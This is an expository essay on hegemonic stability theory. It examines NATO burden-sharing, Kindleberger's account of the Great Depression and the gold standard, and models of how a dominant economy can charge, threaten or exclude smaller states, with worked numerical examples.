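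| Belgium | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.27 | 2.00 |

The annual report showed every member with armed forces reaching 2 per cent in 2025. *Defence Spending* (2026), by the Estonian think tank ICDS, reports that later figures lowered the estimates for Czechia, Slovenia and Albania to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent. For 2026, NATO expects Lithuania to spend 5.33 per cent, Estonia 5.11, Latvia 4.92, Poland 4.68 and Greece 3.65, all above the new core target nine years before the deadline. It expects ten members to spend only slightly more than 2 per cent, and Slovenia 1.61. ICDS puts Europe and Canada's share of the alliance's spending at 42.7 per cent in 2026, up from 30.3 per cent in 2021.

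### Russian behaviour and American threats

Both explanations for the increase have official backing. Reuters' *Analysis-NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026) reports that the members agreed to the 5 per cent target under pressure from Trump. Caleaeuropeana.ro's *Mark Rutte cere aliaților NATO planuri credibile pentru investiții* reports that Rutte, NATO's secretary general, has cited arson, cyberattacks and damage to undersea cables that he attributes to Russia. Governments have reason to cite whichever motive suits their audience, so the timing and location of the increases are better evidence than their statements.

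Trump also pressed the allies to pay more during his first term. Between 2017 and 2020, European and Canadian defence spending grew by 4 to 6 per cent a year after inflation, somewhat faster than in the two years before. The large increases came after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2024, when Trump was out of office, spending grew by 19 per cent, or about 16 per cent without the effect of Sweden joining the alliance. Poland, which borders both Russia and Ukraine, had already raised its spending by 48 per cent in 2023. Olson and Zeckhauser expected that governments in extreme insecurity would not cut back when their allies spend more, and Russia's neighbours are behaving much as they expected.

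Countries farther from Russia moved later. In 2025, the year Trump returned to office, defence spending rose by 58 per cent in Belgium, 45 per cent in Spain and 41 per cent in Canada, and all three reached exactly 2.00 per cent of GDP. Ten members reported between 2.00 and 2.05 per cent. Governments each acting on their own view of the Russian danger would be unlikely to settle on the same number. These members had also accepted that number in 2014 and then largely ignored it for a decade, so American pressure probably explains much of their sudden compliance. But the pressure may have worked only because of the war, since losing American protection is more frightening when Russia is fighting in Europe.

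This challenges Olson's view that a large member cannot make a believable threat. He and Zeckhauser had given reasons why such a threat should fail in an alliance in particular. If the United States stopped spending on defence to make its allies pay, the Soviet Union might conquer it, and the money saved would be of little use. Abandoning a single ally would also be self-defeating if the enemy took that ally and grew stronger.

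Trump made a different kind of threat, hinting that the United States might leave the alliance, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. The United States could leave and still defend itself. Olson's argument also assumes that the largest member has the most to lose from a cutback, which is doubtful when the danger is on Europe's border and an ocean away from America. An ally that thinks it has more at stake than the United States has good reason to take the threat seriously.

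Higher allied spending doesn't prove that the threat worked as a bargaining move. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, a government that expects its largest ally to do less will spend more even if nobody has threatened it. ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026) describes the European members and Canada as filling gaps left by a declining American role. They could be responding to a threat or preparing for a withdrawal they think is coming anyway. Total American defence spending has fallen only slightly so far (1.4 per cent after inflation in 2025), so the allies are reacting mostly to what they expect.

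Some of the explicit American threats involve little money. In June 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that his country's "annual NATO dues" would depend on other members meeting their targets. If he meant the common funds, which totalled about €4.6 billion in 2025, the American share is roughly €0.7 billion. The other members spent more than $570 billion on defence in 2025. He also announced a six-month review of American forces and bases in Europe, which is a much greater concern for the allies.

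Governments can also choose what to count towards a spending target. Italy says it is spending 2.8 per cent of GDP on defence and security in 2026, of which 2.1 per cent is core defence. UA.News' *Italy reports spending 2.8% of GDP on defense and security*, citing Defense News, puts that core spending at €48.3 billion, of which only €23.6 billion goes to the army, navy and air force. Much of the rest goes on items such as pensions and the Carabinieri, a paramilitary police force. NATO's definition allows these items, but Italians would want pensions and police even if they had no allies.

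The threat also risks weakening deterrence, a problem that a property owner lobbying for a tax rebate would not face. NATO deters Russia partly because Russia believes that the United States would fight for its allies. To make the allies pay, an American president has to persuade them that the United States might not, and Russia will hear this too.

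## What a leading economy supplies in a crisis

Keeping the world economy stable is expensive mostly in bad years, whereas NATO's members pay for defence every year. In a slump, a country can protect itself by buying less from abroad, calling in its loans or letting its currency fall, but each of these hurts other countries. Kindleberger's leader has to do the opposite while its own voters are also losing their jobs.

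### The five functions

Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939* quotes Kindleberger's 1973 list of the leader's functions, which are to keep its market open to distress goods, make long-term loans abroad when business is bad, and lend to banks in a crisis. He later added keeping exchange rates fairly stable and coordinating national policies. He thought that Britain had once done all this. According to Basis Point Insight's *Prepare For The Global Euro*, he held that British free trade provided the market and the City of London provided the capital. The rules of the gold standard, under which governments exchanged their currencies for gold at a fixed price, kept exchange rates stable and coordinated national policies.

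Distress goods are goods that producers have to sell for whatever they can get, such as a coffee crop that has lost its usual buyers. If a large country keeps buying, the exporters can still earn the money to pay their debts. If it closes its market, the price falls further, exporters default, and their foreign creditors are in trouble too. Mehrling, in *The World in Depression, a Money View* (2015), notes that Kindleberger repeatedly doubted that buyers' gains from falling prices cancel out sellers' losses. A grower who can't meet his debts must cut his spending at once, while nothing forces coffee drinkers to spend more.

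Countercyclical lending rises when business is bad, so a country that sells less abroad can borrow more and keep up its imports. If foreign lending instead falls along with export sales, the country loses both sources of foreign money and has to cut its imports, which are other countries' exports.

Stable exchange rates keep countries from taking sales from one another by devaluing their currencies. Coordination addresses a similar contest over interest rates. A central bank can attract gold by raising its rate, but as Keynes observed, the benefit comes from having a higher rate than the others. If every central bank raises its rate, none gains gold and borrowers everywhere pay more.

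A lender of last resort lends during a panic, when private lenders will not. A bank may own enough sound loans to cover its deposits but be unable to sell them in a week. An emergency loan lets it pay the depositors who want their money, which gives the others less reason to withdraw theirs.

Like Marshall Plan coal, the loan is a private good that produces a collective good, in this case the end of the panic. If a loan stops a panic in Vienna, banks in Berlin and London benefit whether or not their governments contributed.

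### American loans and the American tariff

American lending abroad faltered before the Wall Street crash of October 1929. A stock market boom that began in 1928 pushed up interest rates in New York and drew money away from foreign bonds. Kindleberger (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, names Germany, Australia and Argentina among the countries that suffered because they depended on American loans. In the third quarter of 1929, new foreign bond issues came to only $80 million.

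After the 1929 crash, American foreign lending recovered, as countercyclical lending should, and reached $430 million in the second quarter of 1930. But much of this was borrowing that countries had postponed while interest rates were high, and the total included the American part of a large loan to help Germany pay war reparations. Investors were already becoming more cautious. From March 1930 the prices of risky foreign bonds fell while those of safe ones held up, and after the Nazis' gains in the German elections that September, foreigners withdrew money from Germany.

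In a passage quoted on the finance blog Credit Writedowns (2011), Kindleberger calls it puzzling that lending had dried up. The rapid fall in interest rates suggested that few people wanted to borrow, but lenders may also have been turning borrowers away, because falling prices made debts harder to repay. If lenders were right to fear not being repaid, a government that lent in their place would have lost some of its money.

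Falling commodity prices made the borrowers' position worse. Producers shipped coffee, copper, rubber and other goods to New York unsold, and brokers bought them there with bank credit. After the crash the banks cut this credit, and prices fell by 10 to 25 per cent. Kindleberger points out that prices fell much less for goods financed where they were produced, such as sugar from American-owned plantations. This suggests that the loss of credit caused much of the fall in prices, though sugar also differs from copper in other ways.

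Exporters now needed an open American market, and Congress made it harder to enter. In June 1930 President Hoover signed the Smoot-Hawley tariff over the protests of 1,028 economists, and more than forty countries retaliated. Kindleberger thought the tariff and the retaliation were a disaster in the deflation of 1930 and 1931, but he rejected the claim that the tariff had caused the crash. The tariff also cannot have started the exporters' troubles, because some producers of raw materials stopped exchanging their currencies for gold as early as 1929, according to *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, a 1987 paper by the economic historian Barry Eichengreen.

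### Vienna, Berlin and London in 1931

In May 1931 the Creditanstalt, Austria's largest bank, got into difficulties. German banks had deposits in Vienna, and London's merchant banks had lent to German banks and firms, so losses spread from one city to the next. Eichengreen and DeLong add that fear spread even without these financial links, because investors could not tell which other banks had similar problems. The panic reached Berlin, then London and New York.

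Austria had few possible lenders. The Bank for International Settlements, an institution for central banks, tried to organize rescue loans, but it had only just opened and was too small. The Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. France and the United States could have lent more, but in Kindleberger's view they had not yet recognized that they had responsibilities beyond their borders.

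Britain itself was soon borrowing, and it raised $650 million in New York and Paris with little delay. Eichengreen's paper puts all the short-term lending to countries under pressure at about $1 billion, which leaves roughly $350 million for all the other countries, including Austria and Germany, where the panic had begun. This total was only about a tenth of the world's short-term international debt, so investors could demand far more than the lenders had provided.

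In September 1931 Britain stopped exchanging pounds for gold, and some two dozen countries then devalued their currencies. A larger loan might have saved the pound if investors had lost confidence in it only temporarily, but it would just have delayed the break with gold if Britain's budget deficit and collapsing exports had made the pound's gold price too high to maintain. Eichengreen thought that even to counter a temporary loss of confidence, the loans would have had to be enormous, larger than was usual when Britain dominated the world economy before 1914 or when the United States did after 1944.

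These loans fit Kindleberger's claim that Britain was unable to stabilize the system, since a country that had to borrow $650 million to defend its currency was in no position to rescue others. They don't fit his claim that the United States was unwilling to, because New York provided part of the money. His account also leaves out France, which provided much of the rest.

### The London conference of 1933

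The United States had another chance to lead in June 1933, when sixty-six countries met at the London Monetary and Economic Conference. More than thirty countries had left the gold standard by then, and the volume of world trade was about a quarter lower than in 1929. Morrison's *The London Monetary and Economic Conference of 1933* (1993) follows the negotiations almost day by day.

Franklin Roosevelt, president since March, had cut the dollar's link to gold in April, and Congress was giving him the power to reduce the dollar's gold content by up to half. He wanted to raise prices at home, and a cheaper dollar helped him do it, so he forbade his delegates to discuss stabilizing currencies. He also forbade them to discuss the war debts that European governments owed the United States, although the Europeans considered these a major cause of the Depression. Interest on the debts had supplied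 almost 6 per cent of the Treasury's receipts in 1931.

American, British and French officials held separate talks on currencies. By 15 June they had a tentative agreement to limit exchange-rate movements while the conference lasted, with escape clauses for all three governments. The news leaked, the dollar rose, American commodity prices fell, and two days later Roosevelt rejected the agreement. He then left on a sailing holiday and sent his decisions to London through naval ships.

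The negotiators tried again with a weaker text. It asked only that countries that had left gold accept a return to it as their eventual aim, at a time and price of their own choosing, and limit speculation in the meantime. Roosevelt's advisers in Washington recommended it, but he refused this too. On 3 July his delegation published a message from him attacking the "fetishes of so-called international bankers". The conference continued until 27 July but achieved nothing more of importance.

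Kindleberger believed that Roosevelt's refusal to lead had prolonged the Depression. Morrison replies that, in Olson's terms, leading would have cost the United States more than its share of the gain. The conference had no plan for making other countries share the costs or for punishing any that cheated, and nearly a quarter of American workers were unemployed. Morrison doesn't estimate the cost or the gain, however, so he shows that Roosevelt's choice was understandable but doesn't prove that it was right.

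The economist Irving Fisher made a more specific defence at the time, saying that Roosevelt could not both fix the dollar's value in gold and raise American prices to their 1926 level. If Fisher was right, two of Kindleberger's functions conflicted. A stable dollar would have slowed recovery in the largest economy, and a recovering American economy would have bought more distress goods.

### Bad monetary policy, or gold itself

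In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz instead blamed the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, for letting the country's money supply shrink by about a third between 1929 and 1933 as thousands of banks failed. According to an Independent Institute review of Mehrling's biography, Kindleberger called Friedman's explanation national, "unicausal" and wrong.

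The Federal Reserve Bank of New York cut the rate at which it lent to banks from 6 per cent in the autumn of 1929 to 2 per cent by Christmas Eve 1930. Prices were falling, so this policy was less generous than it looks. If prices fall by 10 per cent in a year, a borrower who pays 2 per cent interest repays about 13 per cent more in goods than he received. The rate cuts therefore do little to refute Friedman and Schwartz. The economist Peter Temin raised a better objection, that people who spend less also borrow less, so a slump can shrink the money supply just as a shrinking money supply can cause a slump.

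Kindleberger also disagreed with Friedman and Schwartz about what causes bank panics. Carré and Le Maux (2022), in *Financial Instability and International-Lender-of-Last-Resort Theory*, explain that he saw a panic as the end of a long process. During a boom, banks lend against shares or property whose prices are rising, and the new loans push those prices higher. By the time depositors start to worry, the banks are already fragile. Friedman and Schwartz paid more attention to how panics affected the money supply than to the lending that came before them.

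The timing favours an international explanation of how the slump began, since exporters of raw materials were in trouble a year before the American banking crisis of November 1930. But the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in 1929, which hurt those same exporters, so American monetary policy may have been at fault from the start. The two explanations also overlap, because a central bank that kept Americans spending would have kept them buying foreign goods, which is much of what Kindleberger wanted from a leader. The explanations differ mainly over whether other countries would then have needed further help.

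Eichengreen's explanation is harder to reconcile with Kindleberger's. In *Golden Fetters* (1992) he blamed the gold standard. A country losing gold had to raise interest rates and restrict credit, even in a slump, or break its promise to exchange its currency for gold. A country gaining gold did not have to do the reverse, so the system as a whole pushed prices down. France's gold reserves rose from $1,247 million in 1928 to $3,257 million in 1932, and by the end of that year France and the United States together held nearly 63 per cent of the world's central bank gold.

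On this account, countries could recover only after they left gold, so Britain's exit in 1931 was a first step toward recovery, and a loan large enough to prevent that exit might have prolonged the slump. Roosevelt's refusal in 1933 also looks better, because the conference wanted countries to return to gold. This is a serious problem for the third of Kindleberger's functions, but he never gave it up. Tavlas describes him as a "hold-out" who defended fixed exchange rates against Friedman throughout the postwar decades and after.

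Eichengreen agreed that countries had failed to act together. Clarke's *Central Bank Cooperation* traces how American, British, French and German central bankers tried and failed to restore stability between 1924 and 1931. Kindleberger concluded that cooperation without a leader was not enough, but Eichengreen thought such cooperation had worked before 1914, the period Kindleberger used as his example of British leadership.

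### Britain before 1914

Other countries joined Britain on the gold standard as silver fell in price, without British persuasion or force. Britain officially adopted gold in 1821 and remained almost alone for half a century. Between 1814 and 1870 the price of silver in London stayed within 2 per cent of its starting level, so countries that used both metals had little reason to change. After large silver discoveries, the price fell 15 per cent between 1871 and 1881, and 25 per cent by 1891. Countries that kept coining silver now risked inflation, and Germany led a general move to gold.

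Britain's success and the hope of borrowing in London made the gold standard more attractive. But Eichengreen's 1987 paper finds that countries adapted the standard to suit themselves. For example, the central banks of France, Belgium and Switzerland kept the right to redeem their notes in silver.

Once the system was running, London was its centre. By one estimate, traders settled 60 per cent of world trade with bills payable in sterling. When the Bank of England raised its interest rate, money flowed to London from abroad. Other European central banks then raised their own rates and drew money from poorer countries, chiefly outside Europe, which could not resist. The system was stable for rich countries partly because poor ones absorbed the shocks. Latin American borrowers therefore received nearly the opposite of countercyclical lending.

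In several crises London needed help itself. In July 1839 it borrowed £2 million from Paris for three months. Carré and Le Maux cite the economist Thomas Tooke's report that some people in Britain regarded this as verging on "national humiliation". The Bank of France helped the Bank of England again in 1890. Kindleberger noted that in the crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907 the Bank of England would have been a borrower of last resort rather than a lender.

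*Golden Fetters* attributes the system's stability instead to investors' confidence and cooperation among central banks. Investors believed that governments would keep their currencies convertible into gold, so they bought weakened currencies, expecting them to recover. Central banks supported one another, so a country in trouble could draw on more gold than any single country owned. Neither required a single manager, though both may have been easier to achieve with London at the centre. Britain's open market is a stronger part of Kindleberger's precedent, because French gold could not replace British demand for other countries' exports.

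### Whether a panic needs a single lender

Some economists rejected a premise of Kindleberger's argument. They held that financial markets are stable if governments leave them alone, and that the promise of a rescue makes lenders careless. Eichengreen (1996), in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*, sided with Kindleberger against them but still disagreed with him about the Depression.

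He gave the example of a country that owes $20 billion in foreign currency and has reserves of $8 billion. It can pay the interest as long as investors hold its debt. If they all demand repayment at once, it can repay only 40 per cent of the debt. An investor who sees others leaving should therefore leave too, even if he thinks the country is sound. The rush can cause a default that would not otherwise have happened.

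People may also copy one another because they learn from what others do. An investor with good news about a country may still sell after watching eighteen others sell, assuming they know something he doesn't. The next investor sees nineteen sales, although the last one conveyed no new information. Fund managers have another reason to follow the crowd, since a manager who makes the same mistake as everyone else is less likely to look incompetent.

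Everyone in these examples behaves sensibly, and the result is still a panic. Carré and Le Maux point out that this is consistent with Kindleberger's view, since he wrote that each participant could be acting rationally while the market as a whole looked irrational. They also think that models of sudden runs miss his main concern, the years of risky borrowing that leave a country or a bank exposed.

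The example also shows why the size of a rescue matters. A lender that promises the missing $12 billion removes the reason to run and may never have to pay out any of it. A promise of $6 billion still leaves investors $6 billion short, so they have the same reason to get out first. Kindleberger therefore wanted emergency credit between central banks to be unlimited, and the Federal Reserve followed this rule when it lent dollars to some foreign central banks in the crisis of 2007–09. Under the gold standard, no central bank could safely promise unlimited credit, because its gold might run out.

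By this reasoning, the $12 billion need not come from one country. Three lenders that promise $4 billion each would do as well if investors believed all three. Eichengreen called the choice between a leader and cooperation "a secondary question", and his theory of panics does not settle it.

Kindleberger argued for a single lender of last resort because such a lender may have to act within hours, and a group of governments can fail if one important member holds back. A single lender avoids that delay, but it still has to judge whether a borrower is merely short of cash or unable to pay. That can be hard to tell even decades later, and historians still disagree about how far Britain's budget was to blame for the pound's collapse in 1931.

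## How a leader can charge, punish or exclude

A lender of last resort can refuse a borrower, so it can also set conditions for its loans. A leading country can do the same whenever it supplies something it can withhold. It may ask for money, votes or obedience in return, and the countries that agree may end up better or worse off than if the leader had supplied nothing.

### Leadership and dominance

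Kindleberger's *Dominance and leadership in the international economy* (1978; English version 1981) distinguished dominance from leadership. Under the French economist François Perroux's definition, one country dominates another if the second has to allow for what the first does while the first can ignore the second. The United States was dominant in 1928, when its stock market boom drew money away from Germany and Argentina, and neither country could do anything comparable to New York. A leader, by contrast, persuades others to follow a course that may not suit their short-term interests, and bears much of the cost itself. Kindleberger admitted that leadership involves some arm-twisting and bribery, but he worried more about free riders waiting for others to lead than about a leader with too much power.

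Snidal distinguishes benevolent from coercive leadership by who pays for the good. Gilpin, the main source for the coercive version, compared the hegemon to a government that taxes its citizens. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* reports Snidal's objection that Gilpin did not make clear why a state that could tax others would supply the good. Gilpin's answer seems to have been that supplying it makes the hegemon's power acceptable to others. If so, the hegemon would defeat its own purpose by taking more than the good is worth.

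This protects small states only as long as the hegemon wants their approval. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* notes that in the coercive version of the theory, the benefits may go mostly or even entirely to the hegemon. How much it can take depends on what it can do to a country that refuses to pay. If the hegemon can only withhold the good, no country will pay more than the good is worth. If it can also do other damage, such as blocking a country's trade, the country will pay to avoid that too.

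In the worked example, the largest member's six units are worth 60 to each small member. Suppose the largest member can't withhold the good but can threaten each of the others with damage of 130. It can then collect up to 130 from each, and a small member that pays the full amount is 70 worse off than if neither the good nor the threat existed. The largest member collects the same amount however much it supplies, so it has no reason to buy more than the six units it wants for itself.

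When a weak state agrees to pay a leader, an outsider may find it hard to tell whether the state does so voluntarily. It may think the price fair, or it may have had no other choice.

### Selling access

Without exclusion, the largest member in the example buys six units for a net gain of 80, and the other four get 60 each without paying. Suppose it can exclude anyone who doesn't pay, at no cost to itself. Each unit is worth 60 to the largest member and 40 to the others together, and it can now collect the 40 in fees. It therefore supplies ten units, the best amount for the group. These cost 600 and are worth 600 to the largest member alone, so its net gain equals the fees. It can charge each small member up to 100. At that maximum, it gains 400 and the others have no net gain.

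Exclusion raises the whole group's gain from 320 to 400, but the small members lose their previous combined gain of 240. It also makes the largest member's threats more believable. Olson doubted that a large member would cut back on a good it wanted for itself, but by excluding one small member, it loses only that member's fee and keeps all of the good.

In practice, a leader may take only part of what the others gain, because they bargain well or because it wants their goodwill. The table shows the results for different fractions.

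| Fraction of the others' gain that the leader takes | Units supplied | Leader's gain after costs | Gain left to each small member | Whole group's gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 80 | 60 | 320 |
| One quarter | 7 | 145 | 52.5 | 355 |
| One half | 8 | 220 | 40 | 380 |
| Three quarters | 9 | 305 | 22.5 | 395 |
| All | 10 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The leader supplies more as it takes a larger fraction, because its income depends on how much the others gain. Olson made a similar argument in 1993 about secure autocrats, who provide public goods because a more productive country yields more tax. But in this example, each increase in the fraction leaves the small members worse off, because the extra supply doesn't make up for the higher charge.

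Small members do better with a charge if the leader would otherwise supply nothing. Suppose the leader's share of the benefit is 0.4 and six small members have 0.1 each. The leader won't buy the good for itself, because its share is below the threshold of 0.447. If it can take a third of what the others gain, each unit brings it 60 (its own 40 and 20 from the others). It then buys six units and nets 80, and each small member keeps 40 instead of getting nothing. Whether a charge harms small countries therefore depends on whether the leader would have supplied the good without it, which those countries may not know.

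The efficient result also requires the leader to charge each member according to how much that member values the good. Suppose the leader has to charge everybody the same fee, and two of the small members value each unit at 15 and the other two at 5. The leader does best by supplying nine units at a fee of 135, which only the first two will pay. The other two get nothing, although serving them would add no cost. The leader nets 305, which is also the total gain for the group, compared with 320 when everybody used the good without paying.

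### Why a large economy might prefer a tariff

A country that buys a large part of the world's output of a product can charge foreign producers for access to its market without negotiating with anyone. When it puts a tariff on the product, its people buy less, and foreign producers have to lower their price to sell what they make, so they in effect pay part of the tariff. A small country can't do this because it buys too little to affect the world price.

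Suppose a large country imports 40 million tons of grain at $60 a ton. It then imposes a $20 tariff, which raises the price at home to $70 and lowers the world price to $50. Imports fall to 30 million tons. The country saves $10 on each of those tons, or $300 million. It loses about $50 million because its people no longer buy 10 million tons that were worth between $60 and $70 a ton to them, so its net gain is $250 million. Foreign producers lose $350 million, which leaves the world $100 million poorer. A higher tariff would save more per ton but on fewer tons, and economists call the rate that brings the country the largest net gain its optimal tariff.

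This was awkward for hegemonic stability theory, because the country that was supposed to keep trade open had the most to gain from restricting it. Critics such as the political scientist John Conybeare argued that a rational hegemon would choose the optimal tariff over free trade. They conceded that it might open its market for political reasons, but concluded that hegemony was unnecessary for an open world economy and might even work against one.

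The economist Harry Johnson showed in the 1950s that a country with much more market power than its partners can gain from taxing their goods even after they retaliate. If two equally large economies tax each other's goods, both are likely to end up worse off than under free trade. Krasner, in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, notes that the immediate gains from trade generally matter more to small states than to large ones. A large country therefore has less to lose if trade shrinks.

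In an article first published in 1989, Gowa argued that the critics had overstated their case by neglecting how states react to one another and how little states know about one another's intentions. An established firm, for instance, may use limit pricing, keeping its price low so that new firms see little profit in entering the market. A hegemon might likewise forgo the optimal tariff if high tariffs would lead other countries to find substitutes for its market. Gowa acknowledged that limit pricing may fail, because potential entrants know why the price is low.

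Gowa also had to explain why the United States encouraged what became the European Economic Community, a trading bloc large enough to have its own market power. She suggested that Americans saw the bloc as inevitable and wanted to influence its rules while they could. For example, they could insist that it treat American-owned factories in Europe like European ones, so that American firms could avoid its tariffs by producing there.

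Nineteenth-century Britain is the best-known case of a leading country choosing free trade, and the evidence suggests that the choice cost it little. Donald McCloskey estimated that Britain gave up at most 4 per cent of its national income by not imposing an optimal tariff. Douglas Irwin put the loss at about 0.5 per cent in the very short run and much less later, and found that Britain gained if its example led other countries to lower their tariffs. These estimates weaken the critics' argument, since a government might easily forgo so small a gain for other reasons. But they also make free trade a weaker example of a leader's sacrifice.

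Gowa believed that a more serious flaw in hegemonic stability theory was that it neglected the politics of trade between states with no government above them. Without such a government, a state has to consider whether trade will strengthen a future enemy. Gilpin and Krasner had paid more attention to this than Kindleberger had, since they emphasized how economic ties affect the power of states, according to the article *Hegemonic stability theory*.

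### Eichengreen's devaluation game

*Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* uses a simple game to examine whether a large country can discipline smaller ones. Two countries have fixed the value of their currencies in gold. The smaller one can devalue, which makes its goods cheaper and takes sales from the larger. The larger can then cancel this advantage by devaluing by the same amount. Each devaluation also disrupts trade and payments, and the two countries share the resulting loss in proportion to their populations.

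Suppose a devaluation shifts 60 of output to the devaluing country from its partner and causes disruption that costs the two countries 100 together. If they are equal in size, each bears 50 of that disruption. A country that devalued without a response would gain 10. But its partner would respond, because doing nothing would cost it 110 and devaluing too would reduce its loss to 100. Each country would then be 100 worse off, so neither devalues.

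Now suppose the smaller country has only a fifth of the people. It bears 20 of the disruption, so it gains 40 by devaluing. The larger country loses 140, with 60 in lost output and 80 from the disruption. If it devalued in response, it would get the 60 back but suffer another 80 of disruption, raising its loss to 160, so it does nothing. It would not devalue first either, because it would gain 60 and lose 80.

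Eichengreen concluded that a hegemon is unlikely to upset the system but also unlikely to stop others from doing so. He compared it to the dominant firm in a cartel. A small firm can win many new customers by cutting its price, but if the dominant firm matched the cut, it would earn less on all its existing sales. In this game, countries of similar size are the most likely to keep the system stable, which is the opposite of what hegemonic stability theory implies.

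The larger country does better by paying the smaller one not to devalue. Any side payment between 40 and 140 leaves both better off than if the smaller country devalued and the larger one didn't respond, and such payments become more attractive as the countries become more unequal. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* cites Arthur Stein's related 1984 argument that a hegemon has to offer others unequal bargains to get them to adopt free trade.

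Side payments can also encourage threats among equals. A country would rather pay an equal partner slightly more than 10 than lose 100 in a round of devaluations. If the partner knows this, it has a reason to threaten devaluation even if it would otherwise have kept its currency fixed.

The result depends on the large country bearing most of the disruption. Eichengreen recognized that small countries often rely more on foreign trade, so disruption may hurt them more than their size suggests. If the smaller country lost 70 from disruption instead of 20, it would not devalue. The result also depends on the game ending after one round. In the example, the larger country loses an extra 20 by punishing the smaller one, but would lose about 140 if another small country devalued. Punishment is therefore worthwhile if it deters even one imitator. Eichengreen cites James Alt and colleagues (1986),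 who argued that large countries can build a reputation for retaliation most efficiently.

### Threats to cut off access

The larger country in Eichengreen's game has only one punishment, which hurts it as much as anyone. Excluding an offender can hurt the leader less. A conference at Genoa in 1922 proposed that governments fix their exchange rates against one another and hold part of their reserves in other countries. A country that failed to fix its rate would lose the right to hold the others' reserves, and with it some profitable banking business. The central banks never held the meeting meant to put the agreement into effect, so the threat was never tested.

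Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, offer a formal model of such threats. Banks in each country can use a financial service produced at home, a global one controlled by the hegemon, or both. Each service works better the more banks use it, as a payment system does. The hegemon makes every foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a bank that refuses loses access to the global service. It accepts if

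V − T ≥ V°,

where V is its profit with access, T is what it pays the hegemon, and V° is its profit using the home service alone. The hegemon's power over the bank is the difference between V and V°. If the bank earns 100 with access and 70 without it, the hegemon can take up to 30.

A hegemon can demand actions instead of money. The United States, for example, demanded that European banks stop financing trade between Iran and third countries, although such trade was legal where the banks were based. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the hegemon can also increase its future power by pressing banks to use the global service more and their home service less. The home service then gets worse, which makes losing access to the global one more harmful. They find that the hegemon pushes this shift further than would be best for the world as a whole.

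The hegemon loses nothing by punishing a bank in this model, because each bank is too small for its exclusion to matter to anyone else. This is the main difference from Eichengreen's game, where the large country suffers from its own retaliation. A threat to exclude an economy the size of Germany's would fall between these two cases, since the hegemon would lose a great deal of business by carrying it out.

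Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026) describes another source of power, which can also benefit the target. Suppose a firm buys on credit from two suppliers that can partly replace each other. Losing one would cost the firm 50 in future profits, but losing both would cost it 200. If each supplier punishes the firm only for cheating that supplier, each can safely lend it 50, because the firm would gain by cheating on a larger debt. If both stop dealing with the firm whenever it cheats either of them, they can safely lend it 200 in total. A hegemon can organize such joint threats and take part of the gain from the extra credit.

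Clayton and colleagues apply this to China's Belt and Road Initiative, an official programme of loans to other countries. A government that fails to repay may also lose profitable trade with China. This lets poor countries borrow more than they otherwise could and lets China ask for political concessions.

They also model American pressure on European governments and firms to stop using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Because the technology is more useful when others have adopted it, each country that drops it makes it less attractive to the rest, including some that the United States could not pressure directly. European buyers considered only their own losses from giving up the equipment, while the United States also valued the effect on everyone else. The United States could therefore gain more from its demand than its targets lost by complying.

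A world government that favoured no country would also organize joint threats, because they make more trade possible. But it would not use them to collect payments or to alter other countries' trade for one country's benefit. Clayton and colleagues therefore find that the hegemon adds to the world's income but also wastes some of it.

### Why targets look for alternatives

Governments that expect a hegemon to threaten their banks can prepare by supporting a home alternative to the global service. This raises V°, so the banks have less to lose by refusing. In the basic version of the first model, the hegemon takes everything above V°. A country then gains nothing from using the global service, while each bank that uses it weakens the home alternative. Every government therefore bans the global service. All the countries, including the hegemon, end up worse off than if no hegemon could make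 threats.

Clayton and colleagues describe this complete break as a stark result, and their more general model predicts only a tendency in that direction. But one country's withdrawal makes the global service less useful to the others, which may then withdraw too. Each government protects itself without considering this harm to other countries, so together they give up too much trade.

Countries may be able to buy most of the protection at a much lower price, because a hegemon's power rises steeply as it approaches complete control of a good or service. Suppose buyers can switch between suppliers fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 3 (a 1 per cent rise in one supplier's relative price reduces relative purchases from it by about 3 per cent). In the standard constant-elasticity formula, losing a supplier that accounts for 95 per cent of spending makes the service about 4.5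 times as expensive. Losing one that accounts for 85 per cent makes it only 2.6 times as expensive. Moving a tenth of total spending to other suppliers therefore removes more than half of the potential increase in cost.

Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States gets much of its economic power from financial services, while China gets almost all of its from manufacturing. The US-aligned coalition often supplies more than 80 or 90 per cent of the financial services that a target country buys from abroad or could lose access to. These estimates depend on how easily buyers can find substitutes, which is hard to measure. They measure what a target could lose, which may be much more than a hegemon could persuade it to give up.

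### When a hegemon gains by binding itself

A hegemon that keeps everything for itself may lose its customers, so it can do better by promising to take less. Suppose the four small members in the worked example can set up their own version of the good, with a start-up cost of 40 instead of 100. They would supply four units at a total cost of 120 and receive benefits worth 160, leaving each member 10 ahead. Suppose also that they have to decide before the leader sets its fee and can't reverse the decision, perhaps because a law requires their firms to use the domestic version.

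If the others expect the leader to take their whole gain, they build their own version, and the leader supplies six units for itself and nets 80. If the leader can bind itself beforehand to take no more than three quarters of their gain, they stay and keep 22.5 each. The leader then supplies nine units and nets 305, so both sides benefit from the limit.

The same thing happens in Clayton and colleagues' model if the hegemon promises to take only a fixed, sufficiently small fraction of a bank's profits. Foreign governments still discourage use of the global service but no longer ban it. The hegemon offsets their restrictions, so banks use the service as much as they would without a hegemon. Every country is better off than under complete separation. The hegemon would earn no revenue if it promised to take nothing, and a promise to take almost all the profits might not persuade anyone to stay.

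On this view, a hegemon may support organizations such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization because their rules limit its own behaviour. G. John Ikenberry argued in 2001 that the United States gave up short-term chances to exploit others and built a rules-based order in which weaker states had a voice. Clayton and colleagues treat this restraint as a way to preserve power, whereas economists more often see such organizations as serving the whole world's interests.

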